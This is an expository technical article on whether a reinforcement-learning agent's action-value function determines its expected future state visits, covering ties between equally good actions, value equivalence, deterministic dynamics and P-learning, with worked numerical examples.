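# Recovering expected state visits from value functions in reinforcement learning

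## Values, policies and expected state visits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, uses the numerical rewards that follow its actions to learn which actions to choose. Many agents do this by learning an action-value function, or Q-function, which predicts the total reward to come for each available action in each situation. Each prediction is a single number that combines the rewards the agent might collect in every situation it might pass through, and one cannot tell from the number alone which situations those are.

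Expected state visits are how often, on average, the agent will pass through each state after a given choice. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, wanted to use them as explanations, because they show what a choice is expected to lead to. They argued that recovering the visits from a finished Q-function is an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data do not determine a unique answer. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, proved that Q-functions for a rich enough set of rewards determine how the environment behaves, and the visits under any given policy follow from that. The two results do not conflict because they start from different information, and most of the subject consists of working out how much information is enough.

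### The decision process

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. In their draft textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) define it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a discount factor γ and a distribution over starting states. At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are called the transition kernel, or the dynamics. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" means. The sets of states and actions are finite here unless stated otherwise.

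A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards,

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on. Splitting off the first reward gives the Bellman equation, which ties each Q-value to the Q-values one step later:

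Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

An optimal policy earns the highest expected return, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that a single deterministic policy does so from every starting state. The greedy policy for the optimal Q-function, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, is one such policy. If two actions tie, the definition needs a rule for choosing between them, so *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026) specifies a tie-broken greedy policy. Without that rule, the Q-function doesn't determine which of the tied actions the agent takes, and this choice can change which states it visits.

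Q-learning is a common way to find the optimal Q-function from experience. After each observed step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the difference between the old entry and a new estimate, which combines the observed reward with the current value of the next state. The update moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards the new estimate. The algorithm is model-free because it never stores P. The maximum makes the table estimate returns for the greedy policy even while the agent takes some random actions to explore, as Yau and colleagues' agents do during training. Any statement about such an agent's expected visits must therefore specify the policy.

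### Visits as a matrix

Fix a policy, and take a starting pair x = (s, a) and any pair y = (s′, a′). The expected visits from x to y are

M(x, y) = Σ_t γᵗ · Pr(the agent is at y after t steps, having started at x)

with t running from 0, so that the starting pair itself counts as one full visit. Adding the entries for all actions available in s′ gives the expected visits to the state s′. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this object as the successor representation, with the idea that a learner should generalise between states according to how similar their successors are.

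To compute M, write the policy and the dynamics as a single matrix P_π with one row and one column for each state-action pair. Its entry from (s, a) to (s′, a′) is P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′): the environment picks the next state and the policy picks the next action. Multiplying by P_π advances the process one step, so the entries of the power (P_π)ᵗ are the probabilities of being at each pair after t steps. The definition of M then becomes

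M = I + γP_π + γ²(P_π)² + γ³(P_π)³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. Now cut the series off after the n-th power and multiply by I − γP_π. The middle terms cancel and leave I − γⁿ⁺¹(P_π)ⁿ⁺¹. Every entry of a power of P_π is a probability, hence at most 1, so the second term shrinks to zero as n grows, and

M = (I − γP_π)⁻¹.

Agarwal and colleagues show, without using the series, that the inverse exists. Each entry of P_π v is an average of the entries of v, so the largest absolute entry of (I − γP_π)v is at least 1 − γ times that of v. I − γP_π therefore sends no non-zero vector to zero, so it is invertible. In *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) give a third interpretation, in which M(x, y) is a sum over all paths from x to y of each path's probability times γ raised to its length. They work mostly with states instead of state-action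 pairs, but note that their results carry over.

Each row of P_π is a probability distribution over the next pair, so it sums to 1, as does each row of every power of P_π. Each row of M therefore sums to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the total is always 10 discounted visits, and the environment and policy affect only how those visits are distributed over the pairs. At γ = 1 the sum can be infinite, so the undiscounted experiments in the literature, including several by Yau and colleagues, rely on episodes that end.

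Rewards come in with one multiplication. In matrix form the Bellman equation is Q = r + γP_π Q, so (I − γP_π)Q = r, and hence

Q = M r.

Q(x) is the sum over all state-action pairs y of M(x, y) r(y), where M(x, y) is the expected number of visits to y starting from x, and r(y) is the reward for each visit. For a fixed policy, M depends only on the dynamics, so the same M gives the Q-function for any reward.

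An indicator reward is 1 at a single pair y and 0 everywhere else. For this reward, the product M r is column y of M, so each column of M is the Q-function for one indicator reward. Each row lists the expected visits from one starting pair. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses the state version of this result, in which the value of a state under an indicator reward is one entry in that state's list of visits. The Q-functions for all indicator rewards together make up M, provided they are all for the same policy. Blier and colleagues contrast M with the table for an agent that follows a different best policy for each goal. The entries of that table do not combine into values for mixtures of goals, because the agent's behaviour changes from one column to the next.

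Papers scale these quantities differently. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, multiply the visits by 1 − γ, which turns each row into a probability distribution, the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state. Dividing by 1 − γ converts back. The term "occupancy measure" usually refers to the visits averaged over the distribution of starting states. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, define it on the unnormalised scale, and *Revisit Policy Optimization in Matrix Form* (2019) confirms that its total is again 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the occupancy measure by the rewards and summing gives the policy's expected return, which is why Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, can describe ordinary reward maximisation as a linear programme over the occupancy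 measures that the environment allows. However, because the occupancy measure is an average, it does not show which starting pair a visit came from, and this information is needed to explain a particular choice.

The reward convention varies too. Letcher and colleagues attach the reward to the state the agent arrives in. Averaging that reward over the possible next states gives a reward of the form r(s, a), as used here. Their paper also uses M for a different matrix.

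### A three-state chain by hand

A simple example has a start state S, a hallway H and a goal G, with γ = 0.9. In S the agent can "go", which moves it to H, or "wait", which leaves it in S. In H the only action is "go", which leads to G, and in G the only action is "stay". The policy is to go whenever possible.

Starting with (S, go), the agent visits that pair at once, (H, go) one step later with weight 0.9, and (G, stay) at every step from the second onwards. The weights of those last visits are 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.81/0.1 = 8.1. If the agent waits first, it has one visit to (S, wait), and everything that follows is the previous row multiplied by 0.9. The full matrix is:

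| Starting pair | (S, go) | (S, wait) | (H, go) | (G, stay) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (S, go) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| (S, wait) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 7.29 | 10 |
| (H, go) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| (G, stay) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With a reward of 1 at (G, stay) and nothing elsewhere, the Q-function is the last column before the total: 8.1 for going, 7.29 for waiting, 9 in the hallway and 10 at the goal. Going has a higher value than waiting, so the policy is greedy for its own Q-function. If passing through the hallway also earns a reward of 2, the new Q-values can be computed without any new learning. Q(S, go) becomes 0.9 × 2 + 8.1 = 9.9, and Q(S, wait) becomes 0.81 × 2 + 7.29 = 8.91. The Bellman equation gives the same value for going, since the hallway is now worth 2 + 9 = 11 and 0.9 × 11 = 9.9.

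The arithmetic changes only a little when transitions are random. Suppose that "go" from S works half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in S. The expected discounted number v of visits to (S, go), starting there, satisfies v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × v, so v = 1/0.55, or about 1.82. The hallway receives 0.45 × 1.82 = 0.82 visits. Each hallway visit leads to 9 goal visits, or 7.36 in all, so the total across the three is still 10.

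### What the question asks

The row of M for a given pair (s, a) is identifiable if the available information is compatible with only one such row. Whether it can be identified from a trained agent's Q-function depends on what other information is provided.

If an observer has the dynamics and the policy as well as the Q-values, the matrix inverse gives M and the Q-values add nothing. If the observer has the dynamics but not the policy, they can use the greedy policy instead, at least where no actions tie. Wiltzer and colleagues call the calculation intractable in large problems, but the row of M is still uniquely determined. The problem is harder without the dynamics, which an observer of a model-free agent usually lacks. The observer might then have Q alone, Q and the reward, or Q, the reward and the policy. Letcher and colleagues study the last case. They note that the policy usually comes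 from the Q-values anyway, either by choosing the action with the highest value or by a softmax (a rule that gives higher-valued actions higher probability), so Q and the reward often provide as much information as all three.

The chain illustrates the difficulty. With the reward of 1 at the goal, Q(S, go) = 8.1 is also the entry of M for visits to (G, stay). The row must sum to 10, and the starting pair accounts for at least one visit. These constraints don't determine how the remaining 0.9 of a visit is divided among the pairs with no reward. The Bellman equation narrows the choice by linking this row to the others, but how much it does so depends on the environment and the rewards.

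### Two meanings of "expected"

So far, "expected visits" has meant the average number of visits that would occur if the agent followed the policy in the environment. Running the agent many times and counting visits gives an estimate of this average. But people who ask what an agent "expects" often mean the future visits that the training updates built into its Q-values. If the Q-values are wrong, these visits can differ from the true average.

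In the version of the chain where "go" works half the time, suppose the agent learned from a fixed set of ten recorded attempts to go from S, eight of which happened to succeed. Q-learning that replays these records until its values settle will behave as if the success rate were 0.8. The visits implied by its Q-value for (S, go) are then about 1.22 in S, 0.88 in H and 7.90 in G, compared with the real figures of 1.82, 0.82 and 7.36. The implied visits explain why the agent rates "go" at 7.90, but predicting where it will go requires the real figures.

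Yau and colleagues want to recover the implied visits, which their belief map accumulates during training. They note that these visits can differ from those in a forward simulation of the agent because of randomness in the environment, differences between training and testing conditions, systematic bias in the learning method, and the replay of stored experience.

Letcher and colleagues start instead from the finished values. They treat any transition kernel that satisfies the Bellman equation with the agent's Q-values as a possible "subjective belief" of the agent about its environment. This can give the same result. In the example with ten records, an observer who knows that "go" leads only to S or H can write 7.90 = 0.9 [9p + 7.90(1 − p)] and solve for a success rate p of about 0.8, which matches the records.

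The two approaches can also give different results, most clearly when training stops early. If a Q-table starts at zero and receives a single update at (G, stay) with step size α = 0.5, the Q-value there becomes 0.5. A record of the updates accounts for this value as half a visit to the goal, although the true figure is 10. No transition kernel fits the table, because the reward at the goal is 1 and no later value is negative, so the Bellman equation cannot give a Q-value below 1.

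## Why one action-value function does not fix the expected visits

For each starting pair (s, a), Q = M r gives one linear equation in |S||A| unknown expected visits, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, each row of M has 40 unknown entries, and only one Q-value constrains them. Each row must also sum to 1/(1 − γ), which adds a second equation.

The rows cannot vary independently, because they all come from the same environment and policy. This excludes many candidates, but usually not all the wrong ones. In the three-state chain with a reward of 1 at the goal, the Q-value of going from S left 0.9 of a discounted visit unaccounted for. In the original chain that remainder falls on the hallway. Now suppose instead that "go" skips the hallway: it leads straight to the goal with probability 9/19 and otherwise leaves the agent in S. The average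 value of the next state is (10/19) × 8.1 + (9/19) × 10 = 9, which is also the value of the hallway, so no Q-value in the table changes. The visits do change:

| "Go" from S leads to | Q(S, go) | Visits to (S, go) | Visits to (H, go) | Visits to (G, stay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, always | 8.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| G with probability 9/19, otherwise S | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

An observer who has the Q-table, the reward and the policy cannot tell these two environments apart. Knowing the dynamics would be enough to distinguish them. But even an observer who knows the dynamics exactly may be unable to determine the expected visits if two actions have equal Q-values.

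### Ties between equally good actions

In their Theorem 1, Yau and colleagues claim that post-hoc interpretation is impossible in any Markov decision process with more than one optimal policy. By this they mean that nobody can work out the expected future states from the trained agent alone.

The proof consists of one example. An episode starts in s₀, where action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂. One more action then ends the episode. In s₁, a₀ earns 2 and a₁ earns 1, while in s₂, a₀ earns 1 and a₁ earns 2. There are no other rewards and no discounting. The best total is 2 by either route, so V(s₀) = 2, and we cannot tell from this value whether the agent expects to pass through s₁ or s₂.

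The example does not fully prove the theorem. It makes the state value V(s₀) ambiguous, but the explanations that Yau and colleagues want start from a state and an action. For an observer who knows the dynamics, Q(s₀, a₀) = 2 is unambiguous. Action a₀ leads to s₁, where the agent prefers 2 to 1, and then the episode ends. The same reasoning works for every other pair, so every row of M is determined even though the process has two optimal policies. The observer can even answer the contrastive question of how expected future states differ between actions, which Yau and colleagues call impossible. From s₀, one action leads to s₁ and the other to s₂.

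Adding one state fixes the example. Let a state u lead only to s₀ and earn nothing, and set γ = 0.9. The reward of 2 comes two steps after u, so the Q-value of the only action in u is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. Starting from u, the agent makes 0.81 discounted visits to s₁ and none to s₂ if it takes a₀ in s₀, the reverse if it takes a₁, and 0.405 to each if it chooses between the two actions with equal probability. The Q-table is the same in all three cases, so it does not determine the row of M for u, even with full knowledge of the dynamics. Yau and colleagues note that longer chains of similar pieces make the problem worse. Any choice that leads to a later tie has the same ambiguity as u.

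An observer who knows the agent's rule for breaking ties can again work out where the agent will go, but may still not know which visits contributed to the Q-values during training. Yau and colleagues assume that their learner breaks ties arbitrarily during training, so one update to the Q-value of u may use the route through s₁ and the next may use the route through s₂. The final Q-value is 1.62 for any mixture of the two.

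When Yau and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer objected that a single counterexample shows only that post-hoc interpretation is not always possible, which is weaker than showing that it is never possible when several optimal policies exist. Two other reviewers accepted the theorem, and one of them thought it might have profound implications for how people should interpret such agents. Yau and colleagues conceded that correct post-hoc interpretations are sometimes possible, and that for any given agent there is trivially an explainer that describes only that agent. They said the theorem rules out a general explainer that is correct for every agent.

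This weaker claim is correct because several optimal policies can lead to the same state visits, for example if they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, or if the tied actions have identical effects. And if the observer does not know the dynamics, the visits can be ambiguous without any ties, as in the chain with the hallway, which has only one optimal policy.

### The visits that optimal values allow

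When the observer does know the dynamics, linear programming gives the exact set of visits compatible with an optimal Q-function. A linear programme maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The optimal value function V* solves one of these. Writing μ for the distribution of starting states, with every state given some weight, the programme is:

minimise Σ_s μ(s) V(s)

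subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a

As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out, this problem has |S| variables and |S||A| constraints, and it has a companion problem, its dual, whose variables are the entries d(s, a) of an occupancy measure:

maximise Σ_s,a d(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to d(s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ_a d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_s,a P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) for every s′

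The equality is a conservation law requiring that the visits to s′ equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. The two problems have the same optimal value.

The link between values and visits comes from combining the two. Multiply the conservation law for each s′ by V*(s′), add up over all s′, and subtract the policy's expected return from both sides. After rearranging, this gives

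Σ_s μ(s) V*(s) − Σ_s,a d(s, a) r(s, a) = Σ_s,a d(s, a) [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

where Q* is the optimal Q-function. The left side is the amount by which the policy's return falls short of the best possible return. The difference Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is called the advantage of action a. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so no term on the right is negative. The shortfall is zero exactly when every pair with a negative advantage has zero visits. This condition is called complementary slackness. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) contains a proof of the same identity for problems with a finite number of steps, where the values also depend on the time.

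We can check the formula on the chain with the extra state u. Suppose the agent starts in u, goes to s₁ and takes the worse action there, which earns 1 instead of 2. The pair of s₁ and this action has 0.81 discounted visits and an advantage of −1, so the formula gives a shortfall of 0.81. This matches the actual return, which falls from 1.62 to 0.81.

The optimal Q-function and the dynamics together determine the set of optimal occupancy measures, which contains every d that satisfies the conservation law and has no visits on pairs with a negative advantage. (An observer who has V* instead of Q* also needs the reward to compute the advantages.) *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines optimal behaviour for a given reward as this kind of set, with the visits scaled to a total of 1. For an agent that starts in u, the set is a line segment. The pair at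 u has one visit, the two actions in s₀ share 0.9 of a visit, and s₁ and s₂ share 0.81 in the same proportion. If every reachable state has only one action with zero advantage, the set is a single point and the visits are identifiable.

Under this condition, an optimal policy can visit a state-action pair only if the pair's advantage is zero, but a pair with zero advantage may still have no visits. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) uses the condition to argue from visits to values. If the optimal policy takes an action in a state it visits, the inequality for that pair must hold with equality. Arguing from values to visits requires more. The proof in *Boosting the Actor with Dual Critic* (2017) assumes "without loss of generality" that each state has only one best action. This is harmless for finding a good policy, because any of the tied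 actions will do, but it does matter for recovering visits, because it rules out the ties that leave the visits undetermined.

### How often ties occur

Almost no rewards produce ties. Two different lists of visits, x and x′, earn the same return under a reward r only if (x − x′) · r = 0, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves that the rewards satisfying this equation have zero volume. They form a hyperplane, a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the space of all rewards, so a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) builds on the same idea to prove that, for any fixed γ between 0 and 1, almost every reward on states has a unique optimal list of state visits from each starting state.

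With rewards on state-action pairs, a similar argument shows that almost no reward makes two actions tie in any state. Some deterministic policy π is optimal, so Q* = M_π r, where M_π is the matrix of expected visits under π. Actions a and a′ tie in state s only if the rows of M_π for (s, a) and (s, a′) have the same product with r. These rows differ because M_π is invertible, so r must lie on a hyperplane for the actions to tie. There are finitely many deterministic policies, states and pairs of actions, so there are finitely many such hyperplanes, and together they have zero volume. For every reward outside them, the greedy policy is unique, and that policy and the dynamics determine M.

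If rewards depend only on states, two actions with identical effects have equal value under every reward function. These ties don't matter if the observer only wants to know which states the agent visits.

But people don't choose rewards at random. They often give equal rewards to equally good outcomes, or a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else, and both habits tend to put the reward exactly on one of the hyperplanes. For example, an agent might start in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and earn a reward of 1 when it acts in the opposite corner, which ends the episode. There are 70 shortest routes, each of which takes 8 moves and is worth 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 at γ = 0.9. After four moves along any of these routes, the agent is on the five-cell diagonal halfway between the two corners. It makes 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 discounted visits to this diagonal, and for each of the five cells, some optimal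 policy places all of those visits on that cell. In the extreme case of a constant reward, every distribution of visits is optimal, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* points out. All the Q-values are then equal, so the Q-function contains no information about visits.

Near-ties are also a problem when Q-values are learned. If the reward at the end of the route through s₁ in the chain with u is raised from 2 to 2.001, Q(s₀, a₀) is 1.8009 and Q(s₀, a₁) is 1.8, so all 0.81 visits belong to s₁. But if each learned Q-value can be wrong by 0.001, the learned table may reverse the order of the two actions, and an observer using it would then assign all 0.81 visits to s₂. A unique answer for exact Q-values therefore helps little unless the gaps between actions are larger than the errors in the table.

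### Different dynamics with the same values

Now suppose that the observer knows the Q-function, the reward and the policy, but not the dynamics. The value of each state follows from V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a). Rearranging the Bellman equation then gives

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = [Q(s, a) − r(s, a)] / γ

The observer knows every term on the right-hand side, so the Q-function determines the average value of the next state for each state-action pair, but nothing else about where the action leads. Any transition kernel that gives these averages reproduces the Q-table.

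For a given policy, different transition kernels give different matrices M of expected visits. Since M = (I − γP_π)⁻¹, we have P_π = (I − M⁻¹)/γ for γ > 0, and summing the entries of P_π over the next action gives the kernel. Identifying all of M is therefore equivalent to identifying the dynamics, although a particular row may be identifiable when the rest of M is not.

The general name for this situation is value equivalence. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) defines it using the Bellman operator, which takes any function v on states and returns the expected value of r(s, a) + γ v(s′) after one step of a policy. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if their Bellman operators give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. With a Q-function, we can test a candidate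 model on only one function, the agent's own value function, though we can do so for every action.

Grimm and colleagues treat value equivalence as an advantage, because a planner that uses a model only with certain policies and functions can work with any equivalent model, and one of these may be much simpler than the true model. They also prove that when a learner must choose from a limited class of models, the one that best predicts the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even when the class contains one that is. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), summarises the earlier results as showing that models learned using value equivalence can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task and can outperform conventional models of the same capacity. Ignoring parts of the environment is a drawback for explanation. A model of the chain that leaves out the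 hallway can be used to compute returns correctly, but it is wrong about whether the agent will pass through the hallway.

The number of equivalent models is usually large. As Grimm and colleagues note, a transition kernel has (|S| − 1)|S||A| free numbers, since the probabilities for each pair must sum to 1. With 10 states and 4 actions, that makes 360. The Q-function supplies one equation per pair, or 40 in total. If every transition has a positive probability, at least 320 numbers remain free. Grimm and colleagues also give an upper bound on the dimension of the set of equivalent kernels, for m suitably independent policies and k linearly independent functions:

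|S| (|S||A| − mk)

With 4 policies and one function, the bound is still 360, because it does not use the fact that probabilities sum to 1. It reaches zero when m = |A| and k = |S|, which here means 4 policies and 10 functions. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) restates the limiting case, in which only the true model is left if the sets include all policies and all functions. A single Q-function provides only one function, but up to |S| may be needed.

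Because probabilities cannot be negative, action values sometimes determine more of the transition probabilities than a count of equations and unknowns suggests. In the three-state chain, S, H and G have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. Going from H leads to an average next value of 10, the highest in the environment, so it must always lead to G. Waiting in S leads to an average of 8.1, the lowest, so it must always leave the agent in S. Only going from S, with an average of 9, is consistent with more than one distribution over next states.

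Letcher and colleagues note that an average is enough to find the probabilities if there are only two possible next states and they have different values, as in the earlier example with ten recorded attempts. If a third next state is possible, the average is not enough, because there are two unknown probabilities and one equation. It is also not enough if the two states have equal values, because the average is then the same for any probabilities.

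Suppose state x has a single action, which earns no reward and leads to A, B or C, where the agent then stays forever. At γ = 0.9, rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0.2 per step make the three states worth 1, 0 and 2. If x always leads to A, its Q-value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it leads to B or C with equal probability, its Q-value is also 0.9 × (0 + 2)/2 = 0.9. But after the starting visit to x, the expected visits are completely different. In the first environment, the agent makes 9 discounted visits to A and none to B or C. In the second, it makes 4.5 each to B and C and none to A. Mixtures of the two environments also give the same Q-value. Since x has only one action, ties between actions do not cause this ambiguity.

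A method that extracts a model from such a Q-function has to supply whatever the Q-function leaves undetermined. P-learning, a procedure from Letcher and colleagues, starts from a guessed kernel and adjusts it until it satisfies the Bellman equation as closely as possible. They prove that in the tabular case the procedure corrects the parts of the guess that the Q-values carry information about and leaves the rest unchanged. If the guess for x is one third each for A, B and C, the average value is already 1, so the procedure changes nothing. It returns 3 visits to each state, which is wrong in both environments above.

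Different states can have equal values in a maze. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a deterministic maze with a reward only at the goal, where a state d steps from the goal has an optimal value of γᵈ. Whether an action brings the agent closer to the goal can be read from the Q-values, but which of several equally distant states it leads to cannot. Suppose that a cell is three steps from the goal and that only one of its actions leads closer, so again there is no tie for the best action. At γ = 0.9 that action has a Q-value of 0.729. It has this value whether it leads to cell y or cell z, if both are two steps from the goal and so worth 0.81. The agent makes 0.9 of a discounted visit to y if the action leads there, and none if it leads to z. An open grid with four directions of movement and no nearby edges has 4d cells at distance d from the goal, so 20 cells share the value γ⁵.

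Knowing that the environment is deterministic would help with x, since it rules out the even chance of B and C, but not with the maze, where the competing explanations are all deterministic. To tell them apart, the observer needs a reward that gives each state a different value, or outside knowledge such as which cells are next to each other.

In the example with x, collecting more Q-functions for the same reward, with other policies or discount factors, does not help. Changing γ multiplies the values of A, B and C by the same factor, so A is always worth the average of B and C. Changing the policy has no effect, because nothing the agent does in those states alters its reward. Letcher and colleagues turn this into a general result. For any number of states from four upwards, they construct environments in which no single reward on states identifies the dynamics, even if the observer has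 the Q-functions for every policy and every discount factor. In their construction, an action can lead to three states that the agent never leaves, and they shift probability between these states while keeping the expected reward constant. For example, with rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0.2 in A, B and C, they would move a little probability from A, half to B and half to C.

This result assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If the agent had two actions in A with different rewards, changing the policy there would change the value of A but not of B or C, and one could infer how often x leads to A from the resulting change in the Q-value of x. A second reward function would provide similar information. With a reward of 1 per step in A and 0 elsewhere, the Q-value of x is 9 if x always leads to A, and 0 if it leads to B or C.

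## When value functions do reveal the dynamics and the visits

An observer who knows the dynamics and the policy can compute M. If the observer doesn't know the dynamics, one Q-function gives only the average value of the next state for each state-action pair. Knowing that the environment is deterministic, or having Q-functions for several rewards, helps the observer work out the next states.

### Deterministic environments

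In a deterministic environment each action leads to a single next state, so the average is just the value of that state. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, uses this to recover the dynamics from one Q-function. For each pair (s, a), the method computes this value, the target

q(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − r(s, a)] / γ

and picks the state whose value is closest to it. In the three-state chain, going from S has a Q-value of 8.1 and earns no reward, so the target is 9, the value of the hallway. The rival environment, in which "go" leads to the goal with probability 9/19, has the same target, but an observer who knows that the environment is deterministic can rule it out.

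The method fails if two states have the same value. Adamczyk calls a value function δ-separable if the values of any two states differ by more than δ. Suppose that every learned Q-value is within ε of the true one. The learned state values are then also within ε, and the targets are within ε/γ, because of the division by γ. Each target is therefore at most ε + ε/γ away from the learned value of the correct state, and more than δ − ε − ε/γ away from that of any other state. The correct state is the closest one whenever

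ε < δ / (2 + 2/γ)

At γ = 0.99, the errors must be smaller than about a quarter of the gap.

Adamczyk tested the method on an empty 5 × 5 grid with four actions and γ = 0.99. The rewards were random numbers between −1 and 1, with 20 reward functions for each of several gap sizes. With precise values, the method found the right next cell for every state-action pair. It became less accurate as the errors in the values grew, in line with the threshold. These errors came from stopping the value calculation early, which tends to shift all the values in the same direction. Errors from learning are less regular, so they would probably reduce accuracy more.

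The threshold becomes very strict in large environments. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, all values lie between −100 and 100. Among a million states, at least two must have values within about 0.0002 of each other, so the guarantee covers only errors below about 0.00005.

For continuous states, Adamczyk requires the values of any two states to differ by more than L times the distance between them. The error in the predicted next state is then less than (1 + γ)ε/(γL). Letcher and colleagues object that this condition rarely holds in practice. No bounded value function can satisfy it on a region with two or more dimensions. A unit square contains n² grid points at least 1/n apart. Their values would have to be more than L/n apart, and so cover a range of about Ln, which grows without limit as n increases.

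If several states share the target value, Adamczyk suggests keeping them all as candidates and using other value functions to eliminate the wrong ones. These could come from other policies, discount factors or rewards, but some don't help. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, changing γ never separates two cells at the same distance from the goal. Moving the goal can separate them. On an open 5 × 5 grid, a cell's distances from two corners on the same side determine its row and column, so two rewards are enough. The distances from two opposite corners always add up to 8, so the second reward adds no information.

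Mazes of this kind are exceptions. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy in a finite deterministic environment, almost every reward function on states gives each state a different value. A single Q-function then identifies the dynamics. The proof applies the earlier hyperplane argument about ties between actions to pairs of states, and it extends to optimal policies in the same way.

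A designer can therefore make the dynamics identifiable by adding a little random noise to each state's reward. If the states are points in space, a Gaussian reward centred at almost any point also works.

With several rewards, Letcher and colleagues give each state a list of values, one for each reward, and choose the state whose list is closest to the list of targets. This procedure, column matching, works if no two states have the same list. If the lists of any two states differ by at least Δ in total, the errors in each list of targets add up to at most ε, and there are m actions, their proof guarantees recovery when ε < Δ/(2(1 + γm)). The theorem as printed has the factor 1 + γm in the numerator, but this must be a mistake, since they also show that every method can fail once ε reaches Δ/2. If the agent follows the same policy for every reward, the factor becomes 1 + γ, and the threshold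 matches Adamczyk's.

### P-learning

In a stochastic environment the observer needs the probability of each next state. Let V be a table with one row for each reward and one column for each state, containing the state values. For a given state-action pair, let p be the list of next-state probabilities and q the list of targets. The Bellman equations for all the rewards then become

V p = q

Letcher and colleagues attach rewards to the next state, so their Q-values are exactly these targets, and V is the matrix they call M.

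P-learning, which adjusts a guessed kernel to fit the Q-values, solves this equation by gradient descent. In the tabular case, each update is

p ← p − α Vᵀ(V p − q)

where α is the step size. If α is less than 2 divided by the square of V's largest singular value (the most that V can stretch a vector), an initial guess p₀ converges to

V⁺q + (I − V⁺V) p₀

Here V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V, which is the ordinary inverse when V has one. Otherwise, V⁺q is the smallest of the lists that fit the targets as closely as possible.

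Each update adds a combination of the rows of V, so the part of the initial guess orthogonal to every row never changes. That part is the second term of the formula. Each update shrinks the error in the rest of the guess by a constant factor, so the rest converges to V⁺q. If the columns of V are linearly independent, the second term is zero and the initial guess doesn't matter.

Otherwise, P-learning can return numbers that are not probabilities, as Letcher and colleagues point out. For example, the state x leads to A, B or C, with values 1, 0 and 2. With one reward, V has the single row (1, 0, 2), and the target is 1. The guess (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an average value of 0.8, so P-learning adds 0.04 times the row and returns (0.64, 0.3, 0.18), which has the right average but sums to 1.12. One remedy is to move the result of each update to the nearest probability distribution, and another is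 to use a neural network whose outputs are always probabilities.

For large environments, P-learning represents the whole transition kernel with a neural network and estimates the gradient from samples. In a stochastic environment, an unbiased estimate requires two independent samples of the next state. This requirement is a well-known obstacle when the samples come from the real environment, but P-learning draws them from its own model, so the second sample takes very little compute.

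### How many rewards are enough

A small example adapted from Letcher and colleagues shows how several rewards pin down the probabilities. There are three rooms, 0, 1 and 2, and from each room the agent can choose to go to any room or stay where it is. Each of three rewards pays 1 for being in one of the rooms, and the agent has a different policy for each reward:

- For room 0, it goes there from anywhere and stays.
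- For room 1, it goes there from room 0, but stays in room 2 if it starts there.
- For room 2, it goes there from room 0, but stays in room 1 if it starts there.

At γ = 0.5, the table V is:

| Reward of 1 in | Value of room 0 | Value of room 1 | Value of room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Room 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Room 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

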